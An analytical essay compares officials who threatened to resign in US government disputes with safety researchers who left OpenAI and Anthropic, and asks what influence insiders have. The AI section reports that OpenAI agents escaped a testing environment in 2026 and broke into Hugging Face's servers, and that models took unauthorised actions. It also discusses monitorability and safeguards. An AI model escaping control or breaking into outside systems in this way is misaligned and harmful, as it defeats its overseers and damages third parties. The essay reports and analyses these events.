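Three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect calls, emails and records of both without the court orders that the law normally required. He renewed the authorisation about every 45 days, and each time the attorney general certified that it was lawful. For more than a year and a half, John Yoo alone supplied the legal reasoning, from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises presidents on what the law allows. So few people knew about the programme that hardly anyone could have objected to it.

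Jack Goldsmith took over that office in October 2003. He and a colleague, Patrick Philbin, found that Yoo had misdescribed some of what the NSA was doing and had left out a wartime provision of the surveillance law. According to the Intelligence Community inspectors general's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), White House officials told them that December that they would "agree to pull the plug" if the problems proved serious enough. Goldsmith also got the White House to let the new deputy attorney general, James Comey, learn about the programme. When the attorney general, John Ashcroft, fell gravely ill in March 2004, Comey took charge and refused to certify the programme unless the NSA stopped certain activities.

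The refusal alone did not stop the programme. On 10 March Bush's chief of staff and his counsel, Alberto Gonzales, went to Ashcroft's hospital room to get his signature. Ashcroft told them he shared Comey's concerns and that Comey was now the attorney general. The next morning Bush renewed the programme anyway, and Gonzales certified it himself. No law required the attorney general's signature, and the NSA's director agreed to carry on without it.

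Over the next few days the objectors prepared to leave, according to *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2009). Comey and Goldsmith drafted letters of resignation. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 March, Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, wrote by hand that he would withdraw the FBI from the programme, and would resign if Bush ordered it to continue without further legal advice. Daniel Levin, another official, gave Comey a signed letter to use as he saw fit if it would help persuade the White House. Washingtonian (2013) reported that a dozen others were ready to follow Comey and Mueller.

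Later that morning Comey told Bush in private that he could not certify the programme and that Mueller was about to resign. Bush complained that he was hearing about the problem at the last minute. He then told Mueller to work out with Comey how the FBI could take part lawfully. Four days later Comey listed in writing which activities had to stop. Gonzales called Mueller to ask whether he would resign if Bush went ahead regardless, and Mueller said he would have to consider it seriously. The next day Bush decided to change the programme. Comey wrote in an email that "the right thing was done".

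The Office of the Inspector General concluded that the prospect of mass resignations "appears to have been a significant factor", but it could not interview several of the main White House officials. Gonzales denied that the resignations were the reason and said he could not elaborate. Bush's late knowledge of the dispute may also have mattered. *Blissful Ignorance* (2010), Washingtonian's review of his memoir *Decision Points*, noted his statement that he first heard of the dispute on 10 March. If his staff had told him in December, perhaps he would have changed the programme without any threat. But he knew of the dispute when he renewed the programme on 11 March. In the memoir, he also recalled thinking of October 1973, when Richard Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general left office rather than dismiss the Watergate prosecutor, and not wanting to repeat it. This is his own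 account of why he gave way, and it is hard to see what he gained by inventing it.

The objectors had limited success. Bush withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk on 19 March, according to a leaked NSA report summarised by EFF, a digital rights group. Metadata shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. The NSA had a week to stop. In July a judge on the secret surveillance court allowed it to collect email metadata in bulk again, under a new reading of the law. The government had proposed limits, including allowing only ten analysts to search the data and requiring them to have a reasonable suspicion of a link to terrorism. The NSA later broke some of the court's rules.

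The collection therefore stopped for less than four months. Bush had told Comey that he would shut the programme down on 6 May if Congress had not changed the law by then. If he would have kept his word, the threat ended the disputed collection only about six weeks early. Goldsmith had reason to doubt such promises, since he had listed earlier assurances about a shutdown among the White House's "lies". The more lasting gain was that the NSA now had to ask a judge for permission to collect email records at first and, by 2007, telephone records and the content of calls too.

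### The Justice Department in January 2021

After losing the November 2020 election, Donald Trump pressed the Justice Department to support his false claims of fraud. Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of its civil division, drafted a letter telling Georgia officials that the department had "significant concerns" about the vote. The acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, and his deputy, Richard Donoghue, refused to sign it. Rosen told a U.S. House committee in June 2022 that Clark came to him on 2 January 2021 and said Trump might make Clark acting attorney general, but that Clark would decline if Rosen signed the letter. Rosen said Clark told him the next day that he had accepted the job and that Rosen could stay on as his deputy.

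Either offer might have tempted an insider who stayed in order to restrain the government. With one signature, Rosen could have kept Clark, whom he thought dangerous, from taking his job. As Clark's deputy, he could have argued with him every day. Rosen refused both offers and asked to see the President. Meanwhile, Donoghue called the assistant attorneys general, who ran the department's divisions, and asked what they would do if Clark took over. Nearly all of them said they would resign. Donoghue asked the head of the national security division to stay whatever happened, and he agreed.

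By 4:19 that afternoon, White House call logs were already listing Clark as the acting attorney general. At the Oval Office meeting that evening, Trump asked what he had to lose. Donoghue and Steven Engel, who ran the Office of Legal Counsel, both said they would resign at once. Donoghue added that nobody would care about the two of them, but every assistant attorney general would leave within hours and hundreds of other people might follow. Engel said Clark would be left leading a graveyard. Trump kept Rosen as acting attorney general, and the White House counsel, Pat Cipollone, later told the committee that Engel's answer was a turning point.

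Democrats and Republicans drew opposite lessons. The Democratic majority on the Senate Judiciary Committee thought the country had come within half a step of a constitutional crisis. The Associated Press, in a report carried by PBS (2021), wrote that the near-revolt receded only after the warnings of mass resignation. Republicans replied in the committee minority staff's *In Their Own Words* (2021) that Trump had listened to his advisers and had twice rejected both Clark's letter and dismissing Rosen. They also pointed out that on 30 December Trump had accepted Rosen's advice not to sue several states over the election, although nobody had threatened to resign.

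The Republicans had a point about 30 December, when advice was enough. But on 3 January Trump decided only after more than two hours of argument, in which the threatened resignations played a large part. Donoghue also told him that Clark had never tried a criminal case, and Engel said that nobody would read the letter, because all anyone would notice was that Trump had gone through two attorneys general in two weeks. No one can say how he would have decided on those arguments alone.

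The case is unusually informative about whether staying restrained the government, because Clark, the proposed replacement, was in the room and everyone knew what he meant to do. It is less clear how much harm his letter would have done. Engel thought that by late December no state could still change its electoral votes, but the letter might have given official backing to the people who tried to stop Congress from counting those votes on 6 January. Trump repeated the same claims to the crowd that day, so the officials had kept the department out of his campaign but had not ended it.

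A successor may be better than feared, as Trump's choice of another replacement shows. In early January he forced out BJay Pak, the federal prosecutor in Atlanta, and bypassed the normal line of succession to appoint Bobby Christine, whom he expected to "do something" about fraud. Pak told the Senate investigators that Christine was ethical and capable.

### Why the threats worked

In both disputes, the president had heard the objection and found a way round it, then changed course after learning that many people would leave together. George Ball believed that his resignation over Vietnam would have made headlines for a day, and Donoghue said much the same about his own. A president can usually replace one official the same day. In January 2017 the acting attorney general, Sally Yates, told the Justice Department not to defend Trump's first ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries.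 Trump dismissed her that night, and her successor reversed the instruction.

Comey's group had taken months to form. Philbin had persuaded the White House to let Goldsmith in on the secret, and Goldsmith had done the same for Comey. Earlier, the White House had refused to let Ashcroft tell his chief of staff and the previous deputy attorney general. Each additional person who knew could check the legal reasoning and refuse to go along with it.

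The two presidents and their officials also had different amounts to lose. Bush faced an election in less than eight months, and resignations on that scale might have exposed a secret programme. Trump had 17 days left in office, so his officials would have given up little by resigning. Rosen joked that losing his job would have given him 17 days of holiday. Insiders who would give up a career by leaving might not be as firm.

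Some of the people who objected meant to stay. James Baker, who dealt with the surveillance court for the Justice Department, considered resigning in 2004 but decided against it, partly because it frightened him that the White House would accept mass resignations rather than change the programme. He also had some job protection as a career official, and he wanted to protect his staff and the government's relationship with the court. He later helped write the application that brought the email collection under the court's supervision. His colleagues' readiness to leave had helped make that possible, but someone still in government had to write the application.

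### Haass, Short and the Iraq war

Richard Haass ran the State Department's policy planning staff before the invasion of Iraq. In his memoir *War of Necessity, War of Choice* (2009), he wrote that he had been about 60 to 40 against the war. In July 2002 he raised his doubts with Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, who told him that Bush had in effect made up his mind. Haass favoured going through the United Nations, and that autumn his boss, Colin Powell, helped persuade Bush to do so. Inspectors returned to Iraq, but the United States invaded in March 2003. Haass left in June to head the Council on Foreign Relations.

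Haass argued that no organisation could function if people resigned whenever they lost a 60–40 decision. This is sensible, and it doesn't depend on claiming that he restrained the war. But an official can also settle on 60–40 because it is comfortable, with enough doubt to feel independent but not enough to resign. If the detour through the United Nations did any good, Powell and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, who also wanted it, have a better claim to the credit than Haass.

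On 9 March 2003 Clare Short, Blair's international development secretary, called him reckless on the radio and said she would resign if Britain went to war without a UN mandate. Robin Cook, the leader of the House of Commons, resigned eight days later, but Short stayed and voted for the war. In *An Honourable Deception?* (2004), she wrote that Blair had assured her the United Nations would lead the reconstruction, and she thought she could help Iraqis by seeing that through. She resigned on 12 May, saying he had broken his word. Later that month the Security Council recognised the United States and Britain as the occupying powers and gave the United Nations a much smaller role than she had wanted.

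Short had allies and, at first, a clear demand, but she exchanged it for a promise that Blair could not keep without Washington's consent. Two days after her radio interview, the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had said publicly that the United States could invade without British troops. Her resignation would have hurt Blair most before Parliament voted on 18 March, when 139 Labour MPs rebelled, though he would probably still have won with Conservative support. By May the war had been fought and she had little left to bargain with. In 2016 the official inquiry into the war, under Sir John Chilcot, called Britain's preparations for its aftermath wholly inadequate, which is strong evidence that she had not secured the reconstruction she stayed for.

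### Did careful lawyers help Trump's policies survive?

Erica Newland worked in the Office of Legal Counsel from 2016 to 2018. In an article that beSpacific excerpts, she wrote that she had no illusions about Trump but chose to stay. According to Law & Crime's *Former Department of Justice Attorney Apologizes for Tailoring Trump's Executive Orders*, her job was essentially to revise his orders so that they complied with the law. In *‘I’m Haunted by What I Did’ as a Lawyer in the Trump Justice Department*, Newland (2020) argued that this work had helped him rather than restrained him. If the department's lawyers had left early on, she argued, lawyers like those who represented his campaign after the 2020 election would have had to defend his policies, and judges would have seen through them.

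The travel ban fits her argument fairly well. Courts blocked the hastily written first version within days. The Supreme Court upheld the third, by five votes to four, in June 2018. But the later versions also exempted permanent residents and people who already had visas, so the lawyers who made the ban more durable may have made it less harmful too. Suppose that a crude order would harm 1,000 people and has a 20 per cent chance of surviving in court. Careful drafting cuts the number to 600 but raises the chance to 70 per cent. The expected number of people harmed rises from

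0.2 × 1,000 = 200

to

0.7 × 600 = 420

The lawyer's editing would do no good unless she got the number below about 286. This leaves out the harm a crude order does before a judge can stop it, which was considerable for travellers stranded at airports in January 2017.

Newland's comparison with the campaign's lawyers is weaker. They lost mainly because they had no evidence of fraud, so better lawyers would have lost too. Good lawyers also failed to save some of the administration's policies. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected a plan to add a citizenship question to the census because it found the official reason contrived.

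Newland was also describing what would have happened if lawyers had refused *collectively*, as the passage reprinted by Immigration Courtside shows. If she alone had left in 2017, somebody else would have revised the orders. Her argument is a good reason for a group of lawyers to agree to leave, but it doesn't show that her own decision to stay made things worse. She seems to have seen it as a shared failure, since the apology quoted by Fox News was for what she and others had done as members of a professional class. Newland (2021) also wrote that she recognised her colleagues' predicament in an article by the philosopher David Luban on lawyers who serve a terrible government in the hope of preventing something worse.

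Her argument can be applied even to the success of 2004. After Goldsmith forced the government to stop part of the surveillance programme, he completed a 108-page memorandum that gave much of the rest a firmer legal basis. A critic of mass surveillance might reasonably say that he, too, had helped the programme survive. Goldsmith would not have considered that a failure, because he thought the government needed to watch terrorists but had to do it lawfully.

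Miles Taylor made the opposite claim to Newland's while still in office. In September 2018, as an official at the Department of Homeland Security, he wrote anonymously in the *New York Times* that many senior officials were working to frustrate Trump's worst inclinations. He gave the example of Russian spies whom Trump had been reluctant to expel after a poisoning in Britain. The United States did expel 60 Russians, so officials may well have made a difference there. But Taylor's department separated thousands of migrant children from their parents that year. In *A Warning* (2019), also anonymous at first, he admitted he had been wrong about the quiet resistance, because appointees were never going to steer Trump in the right direction for long.

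Taylor and Newland could both be right about particular decisions. An official who quietly lets a bad idea drop has restrained the government, while one who turns it into a workable policy may have enabled it. The same official can do both, and will probably remember the restraint more easily.

### Officials in Trump's second term

Erez Reuveni, an immigration lawyer at the Justice Department, had defended the first Trump administration's policies in court. According to his June 2025 complaint, described in Salon (2025), someone suggested that the department might have to swear at the courts and ignore an order blocking deportations to El Salvador. Reuveni said he had repeatedly warned colleagues to obey the courts, with little success. In April he admitted to a judge that the government had deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia by mistake, and the department dismissed Reuveni. The New Republic's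 *The Attorney Who Refused to Help Trump Break the Law* notes that Attorney General Pam Bondi had already told the department's lawyers to advocate "zealously" for the government.

The Supreme Court told the government to facilitate Abrego Garcia's return, and he came back in June to face criminal charges. The judges probably had more effect than Reuveni's honesty did, since the government had already admitted the mistake in a written statement to the court. Reuveni still did something worthwhile by not misleading a judge.

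A dispute in February 2025 gives less support to the idea that collective resignation works. The Justice Department ordered prosecutors in New York to drop corruption charges against the city's mayor, Eric Adams. Danielle Sassoon, who led the office, resigned instead, and several prosecutors in New York and Washington followed. One of them, Hagan Scotten, wrote that the department would eventually find somebody foolish or cowardly enough to file the request. A veteran prosecutor did agree to file it, reportedly so that his colleagues would not lose their jobs. The judge dismissed the charges in April, but he did so permanently, so that the department could not pressure Adams by threatening to revive them. The resignations did not change the department's decision, but they may have helped the judge, because Sassoon's letter had made public her suspicion of a bargain with the mayor.

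### What separates the cases

| Case | Control of a necessary step | Allies | Specific demand | Ready to leave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance, 2004 | Partial: the FBI's help, but not the signature | Many | Stop certain activities | Yes | Stopped, then resumed under a court |
| Justice Department, 2021 | Partial: running the department | Many | Don't appoint Clark | Yes | Trump kept Rosen |
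| Haass, 2002–03 | None | Few | Go through the UN | No | War after a delay |
| Short, 2003 | None | Some | A UN mandate, then a UN-led reconstruction | Not when it mattered most | Neither |
| Newland, 2016–18 | Shared with replaceable colleagues | No organised group | None | Not as a protest | Probably narrower but more durable orders |
| Taylor, 2018 | Varied | Some, in secret | None | Not at the time | Mostly impossible to check |
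| Adams case, 2025 | None: another lawyer could sign | Several | Keep the charges | Yes | Charges dropped |

The Adams case differed from the two successes only in that the officials who objected did not control a necessary step. The leadership needed just one lawyer to file the request to dismiss the charges, and any lawyer in the department could do it. In 2021, Clark could have signed his letter himself, but he needed other officials to run the department. Mueller's control of the FBI was more useful than Comey's signature, because the NSA passed its leads to the FBI to investigate.

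A threat to resign together also works only if the president would mind the resignations. Bush feared a repeat of the 1973 Saturday Night Massacre, and Trump asked what he had to lose and disliked the answer. If a president would be glad to see the objectors go, their resignations just mean he doesn't have to dismiss them.

These cases are too few and too famous to establish a rule. Investigators study the disputes that nearly bring down a department, while an official who privately talks a minister out of something leaves no record. Rosen's advice of 30 December would probably be unknown if there had been no crisis the following weekend. The cases show that objections alone can fail, even when they come from the acting attorney general, but not that insiders restrain governments only by threatening to leave.

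A specific demand also helps an insider see when she has failed. Short could tell by May 2003 that she had not got what she stayed for. An official who stays to moderate a president's worst inclinations may never have such clear evidence of failure, because there is always something worse that the president has not yet done.

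## What influence do people who left AI companies over safety say they had?

The Justice Department disputes left call logs, handwritten notes and sworn testimony. When people quit an AI company over safety, they usually leave behind a social media thread, a letter to colleagues or an interview, and outsiders seldom see the company's own records. Those who quit mostly talk about the company, for instance saying that it moves too fast or spends too little on safety, and say much less about what they changed there. Even if a researcher is right that her company is reckless, she may have made it a little less reckless.

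The table covers twelve people who left OpenAI or Anthropic between 2024 and 2026. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

| Who | Post and time there | What they worked for | What they say came of it | How they left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team; about 3 years | More of the company's effort on safety | New training methods, but a shortage of computing power | Resigned, May 2024, after a long dispute over priorities |
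| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI; about 2 years | A "pivot to safety" | Little changed | Resigned, April 2024, having lost confidence in the company |
| William Saunders | Safety researcher, OpenAI; 3 years | Ways to understand and check models | Published research | Resigned, February 2024, having lost faith in its decisions |
| Miles Brundage | Head of policy research, then adviser, OpenAI; 6 years | Readiness for AGI | Outside testing and the first safety reports | Resigned, October 2024, partly to publish freely |
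| Rosie Campbell | Policy researcher, OpenAI; about 3½ years | Safety rules, then policy for advanced AI | Research that the company supported | Resigned, late 2024, after the AGI Readiness team closed |
| Steven Adler | Safety researcher, OpenAI; 4 years | Product safety and tests for dangerous abilities | A ban on erotic uses | Left, November 2024, alarmed by the pace of AI |
| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic; about 2 years | Defences against misuse | Defences in use against AI-assisted bioterrorism | Resigned, February 2026, citing pressure on the company's values |
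| Zoë Hitzig | Researcher, OpenAI; 2 years | Foreseeing the harm AI might do | Some early safety policies | Resigned, February 2026, over advertising |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, OpenAI then Anthropic; 3 years in all | More capable models | No restraining effect claimed | Resigned, September 2026, over the race to superintelligence |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni | Safety researchers, OpenAI | Outside evaluation, and models that people can monitor | Support from some directors and executives, for Balesni's work | OpenAI dismissed them, autumn 2026 |

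### The work they are proud of

Sharma made the strongest claim. He wrote in his resignation letter that he had achieved what he wanted to at Anthropic, though most news reports quoted his warning that "the world is in peril". He listed research on why AI models flatter their users, defences against people who want a model's help with bioterrorism, and one of the first safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He said the company had put the defences into production. A filter that blocks dangerous answers does some good even if managers never read the research behind it. But OpenAI introduced similar defences in 2025, so Anthropic would probably have had some without him, perhaps later or less effective ones.

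He was less satisfied with how the company lived up to its values. According to ABC15's *AI safety shake-up*, he suggested that it had become difficult to make sure the company's principles really guided what it did. He saw no contradiction between succeeding at his own projects and failing at this.

When Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he listed his team's achievements, starting with InstructGPT, a language model the team had trained on people's ratings of its answers. This work changed OpenAI's product a great deal, since the company later used much the same method for ChatGPT. But a model that does what users ask is also much easier to sell, so it is unclear whether the team's influence restrained the company or sped it up.

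In his farewell essay, Brundage claimed influence over OpenAI's procedures. He credited himself and his colleagues with starting its programme of external red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release, and with driving the first several system cards, the reports on risks and test results that OpenAI publishes alongside a model. Other companies now publish such reports too. But Obsolete, a newsletter on the politics and economics of AI, reported that in April 2025, six months after Brundage left, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model and so didn't need one. OpenAI had kept the practice after he left, but it could still decide which models the practice covered.

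Adler saw something similar happen to his work. He wrote in the *New York Times* in 2025 that his product safety team had discovered in 2021 that people were using a text adventure game built on OpenAI's model for sexual fantasies. OpenAI then barred erotic uses, but in October 2025 it announced that it would allow them for adults. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed the change, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

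Campbell was the most grateful of those who left in 2024. She had joined in 2021 to help set up safety policies for businesses that build on OpenAI's models, and later studied dangerous capabilities and the possible sentience of AI systems. In a farewell message to colleagues, she said she was glad the company had supported this neglected and slightly weird research. She was leaving because Brundage had gone, the AGI Readiness team had closed, and she could no longer see a place for the work. She didn't say OpenAI had released any model later or differently because of her work.

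### What they could not change

Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that he had urged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to "pivot to safety" by spending more on guarding against the risks and less on racing ahead. He said Altman had seemed to agree, but nothing much changed. Few employees get to make such a request to the chief executive in person and hear him agree, so Kokotajlo could easily have counted the conversation as a success if he had not checked what the company did afterward.

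Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that his doubts had been growing since before November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, soon took him back, and lost three members who had focused on the safety of AGI. He said those events more or less settled the matter for him, and he resigned about five months later. He also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what they could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Brundage, who was more senior and left on better terms, also gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving. Their agreement makes the complaint somewhat more credible, although both men worked on policy and may have had the same disputes in mind.

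Hitzig came closest to saying that she had overestimated what she could do. In her *New York Times* essay, she wrote that she had helped shape how OpenAI built and priced its models and had guided some early safety policies. She had once believed she could help the people building AI get ahead of the problems it would cause, but she gradually realised that the company seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. She resigned over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, whose users, she said, had confided in it an unprecedented "archive of human candor".

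Saunders has said more about OpenAI than about himself. He told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that he had resigned because he no longer trusted the company to make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. He also said that for long periods hundreds of engineers, himself included, could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models. That charge is serious, but it doesn't show whether Saunders ever tried to fix the problem.

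Some employees could not have judged their influence. One former OpenAI employee wrote to Obsolete that details of safety procedures were so closely held that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". Someone in that position could write a policy, see the company adopt it, and never learn whether anyone followed it.

By their own accounts, these people succeeded mostly with things that required little of the company or also helped its business, and failed when they asked it to slow down or give up a scarce resource. Sharma's defences are a partial exception, since such filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. The pattern fits research on influence at work, which suggests that people underestimate their chances with small requests but may overestimate them with large ones. The pattern may be weaker than it looks, because people who got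 something large are less likely to resign and tell reporters about it.

### Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In July OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

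Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies to keep advanced models monitorable, so that people can still follow what a model is doing and catch it misbehaving. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three researchers for putting safety above its near-term interests. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

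OpenAI says an investigation found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' contributions to safety and denied that the company had punished them for raising concerns. OpenAI has not said publicly which information they mishandled or which policies they broke. No outside body is known to have examined either side's account, so it would be rash to conclude from the dismissals that OpenAI punishes dissent, or to assume that the researchers did nothing wrong.

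In an open letter, the three wrote that directors and executives had supported Balesni's work, and that he had kept his managers informed throughout. They were claiming that he had access to leadership, but that access didn't save his job. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to keep supporting open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders. OpenAI had removed the three researchers, but according to Bot Mutiny, its memo agreed with all of their recommendations. If the company carries them out, the researchers may have restrained it after all, though it will be hard to separate their effect from that of the Hugging Face scandal.

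Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, sent the board a memo saying that the company's security was too weak. Thezvi's *OpenAI #8* reports that he said he received an official warning for the memo, and that when OpenAI fired him in 2024, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI later said that the concerns he had raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal.

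### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 drew far more attention than any before it. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or to call for different conditions.

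Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from enormous amounts of text. His job was to make models more capable, and he has not described trying to restrain either company from inside. The influence of someone in his position depends on how much faster the work went because he was there, and on whether his successor will do it just as well.

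According to Axios' *Scoop*, he left Anthropic after four months, giving up shares that would have vested two months later. He still owns shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. He also thought some colleagues were excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China. So his charge of irresponsibility was about the race itself, and he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its own safety rules. His admission about safety makes his testimony more credible, since someone trying to do as much damage as possible would be unlikely to volunteer it.

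Several people who had stayed supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, agreed the next day that AI could kill everyone. He also wrote that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

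In that reply, Hubinger made no claim about his own influence and gave no reason for staying, except perhaps his belief that Anthropic was trying its best. The Next Web's explanation was that nobody thinks they can stop alone, because stopping would give the lead to whoever is least worried. That is the outlet's interpretation, though Hubinger may well agree with it, and Holden Karnofsky has defended a version of the argument at length.

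In an online discussion, Hubinger called Anthropic very good, but told readers to allow for the fact that he works there. When a critic claimed that the company had not defined the dangerous capabilities that would require stricter safeguards, he answered that its policy defined them clearly, and that staff had tested Claude Opus 4 against two of the thresholds before releasing it. He was claiming that a check inside the company worked, and anyone can compare that claim with the published test results. His example is weaker evidence that the check could have stopped a release, because the model came out below both thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic also abandoned a commitment in the same policy that it had promised to keep regardless of what its rivals did.

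In the essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger lowered his estimate of the chance that a model becomes hostile in pretraining alone from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent. The change reflected well on his employer, but he still argued that the larger problem was unsolved. None of this shows how much difference his presence at the company makes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The blogger paddo (2026) pointed out in *I Agree With Jacob* that the two men agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. Coxon had suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable. Amodei had just published an essay in favour of pacing the work, but he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A critic inside the company could take Amodei's agreement as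 a great success, but that depends on whether Anthropic trains or releases anything later than it otherwise would have.

### Computing power, a petition and safeguards

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be spent over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI founder and its chief scientist. A public promise of a specific amount is easier to check than most claims about influence. Obsolete cites Fortune's report that the team never got the computing power. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, the month he and Sutskever left. The company said it was redistributing the work across the company, according to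 Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

Fortune relied on anonymous people who knew the team, so this evidence isn't fully independent of the insiders. OpenAI might also say that it had four years to keep the promise and the team lasted only ten months. But even with a written commitment, a founder and a head of alignment could not get the resource they considered most important. A junior safety researcher with a friendly manager and no such commitment has little reason to expect more.

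Sutskever's farewell was much warmer than Leike's. In an article on Leike's departure, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, Goldman and Kahn (2024) quote Sutskever as confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". The two men had led the same team and left in the same week, but their statements give quite different pictures of the company.

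In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and founders of Anthropic. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, they asked the US government to support a mechanism to "deliberately pace" AI development. By September, more than 1,300 people had signed.

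Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, partly in response, took steps to pause training while they investigated how their models had taken unauthorised actions. This is the best evidence that a large group of AI employees changed what their companies did. But the companies had other reasons to pause. Their systems had just attacked outsiders or might have harmed them, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The pauses were also limited. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

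It is also hard to call the petition an appeal from below, because some of the signers ran the companies. The petition asked the government to act, so a company could support it and keep training in the meantime. Pachocki, the chief scientist of the company that began the new training run in August, has said that he favours both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company.

An insider who works on safeguards might take the absence of a catastrophe so far as proof of a restraining effect. But it may owe more to what the models cannot yet do than to any safeguard. Even then, the same safeguards may matter more later. As a rough illustration, multiply the chance that a model tries to cause a catastrophe by the chance that it is able to. Suppose that the first is 10 per cent and the second 1 per cent, and that safeguards stop half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.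 They cut the risk from

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.1%

to 0.05 per cent, a gain of a twentieth of a percentage point. If a later model has a 50 per cent chance of being able to do it, the same safeguards cut the risk from

0.10 × 0.50 = 5%

to 2.5 per cent. They now achieve fifty times as much, and the company is also fifty times as dangerous. An insider could truthfully say that her work had never been more valuable, in a year when she ought to be more worried than ever about the institution she works for. The example also assumes that the safeguards work as well on the stronger model as on the weaker one, which nobody can take for granted.

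### Whose accounts reach the public?

Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left in the months before August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Only a few publicly explained why. Others changed jobs within the company. In 2025 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had headed the team responsible for preparing for catastrophic risks, announced that he had become an intern on a healthcare team. He said he was happy to be building things again after years of management. His announcement is consistent with his thinking the safety work was in good hands or with his having given up on it.

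For some time, contracts also kept people quiet. Departing OpenAI employees had to agree never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would remove the harshest terms and released most former employees from them. It also set up a hotline for staff to raise concerns anonymously, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements and said the same year that it would not enforce them. The way Kokotajlo left helped bring about the change in OpenAI's contracts, which is among the best-documented successes of anyone in the table.

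Statements from before that change are therefore a poor sample of what people thought, since those who objected most strongly had to risk a great deal of money. Even after the change, people still had a duty to keep company secrets. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the right to warn the public, and all four who still worked at OpenAI signed it anonymously. Two years later more than a thousand people signed the petition on pacing, which suggests that speaking up had become safer, or at least that asking the government for help was safer than criticising an employer. After OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, Wang wrote that the message to everyone still there was that they "could be next, without being told why".

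Money can bias these accounts in either direction. Employees who hold shares can lose money by frightening investors. Coxon said he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's value. His OpenAI shares give him a small reason to criticize OpenAI, his previous employer, less harshly, but he did not hold back. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, so he had some reason to view Anthropic more favorably than OpenAI.

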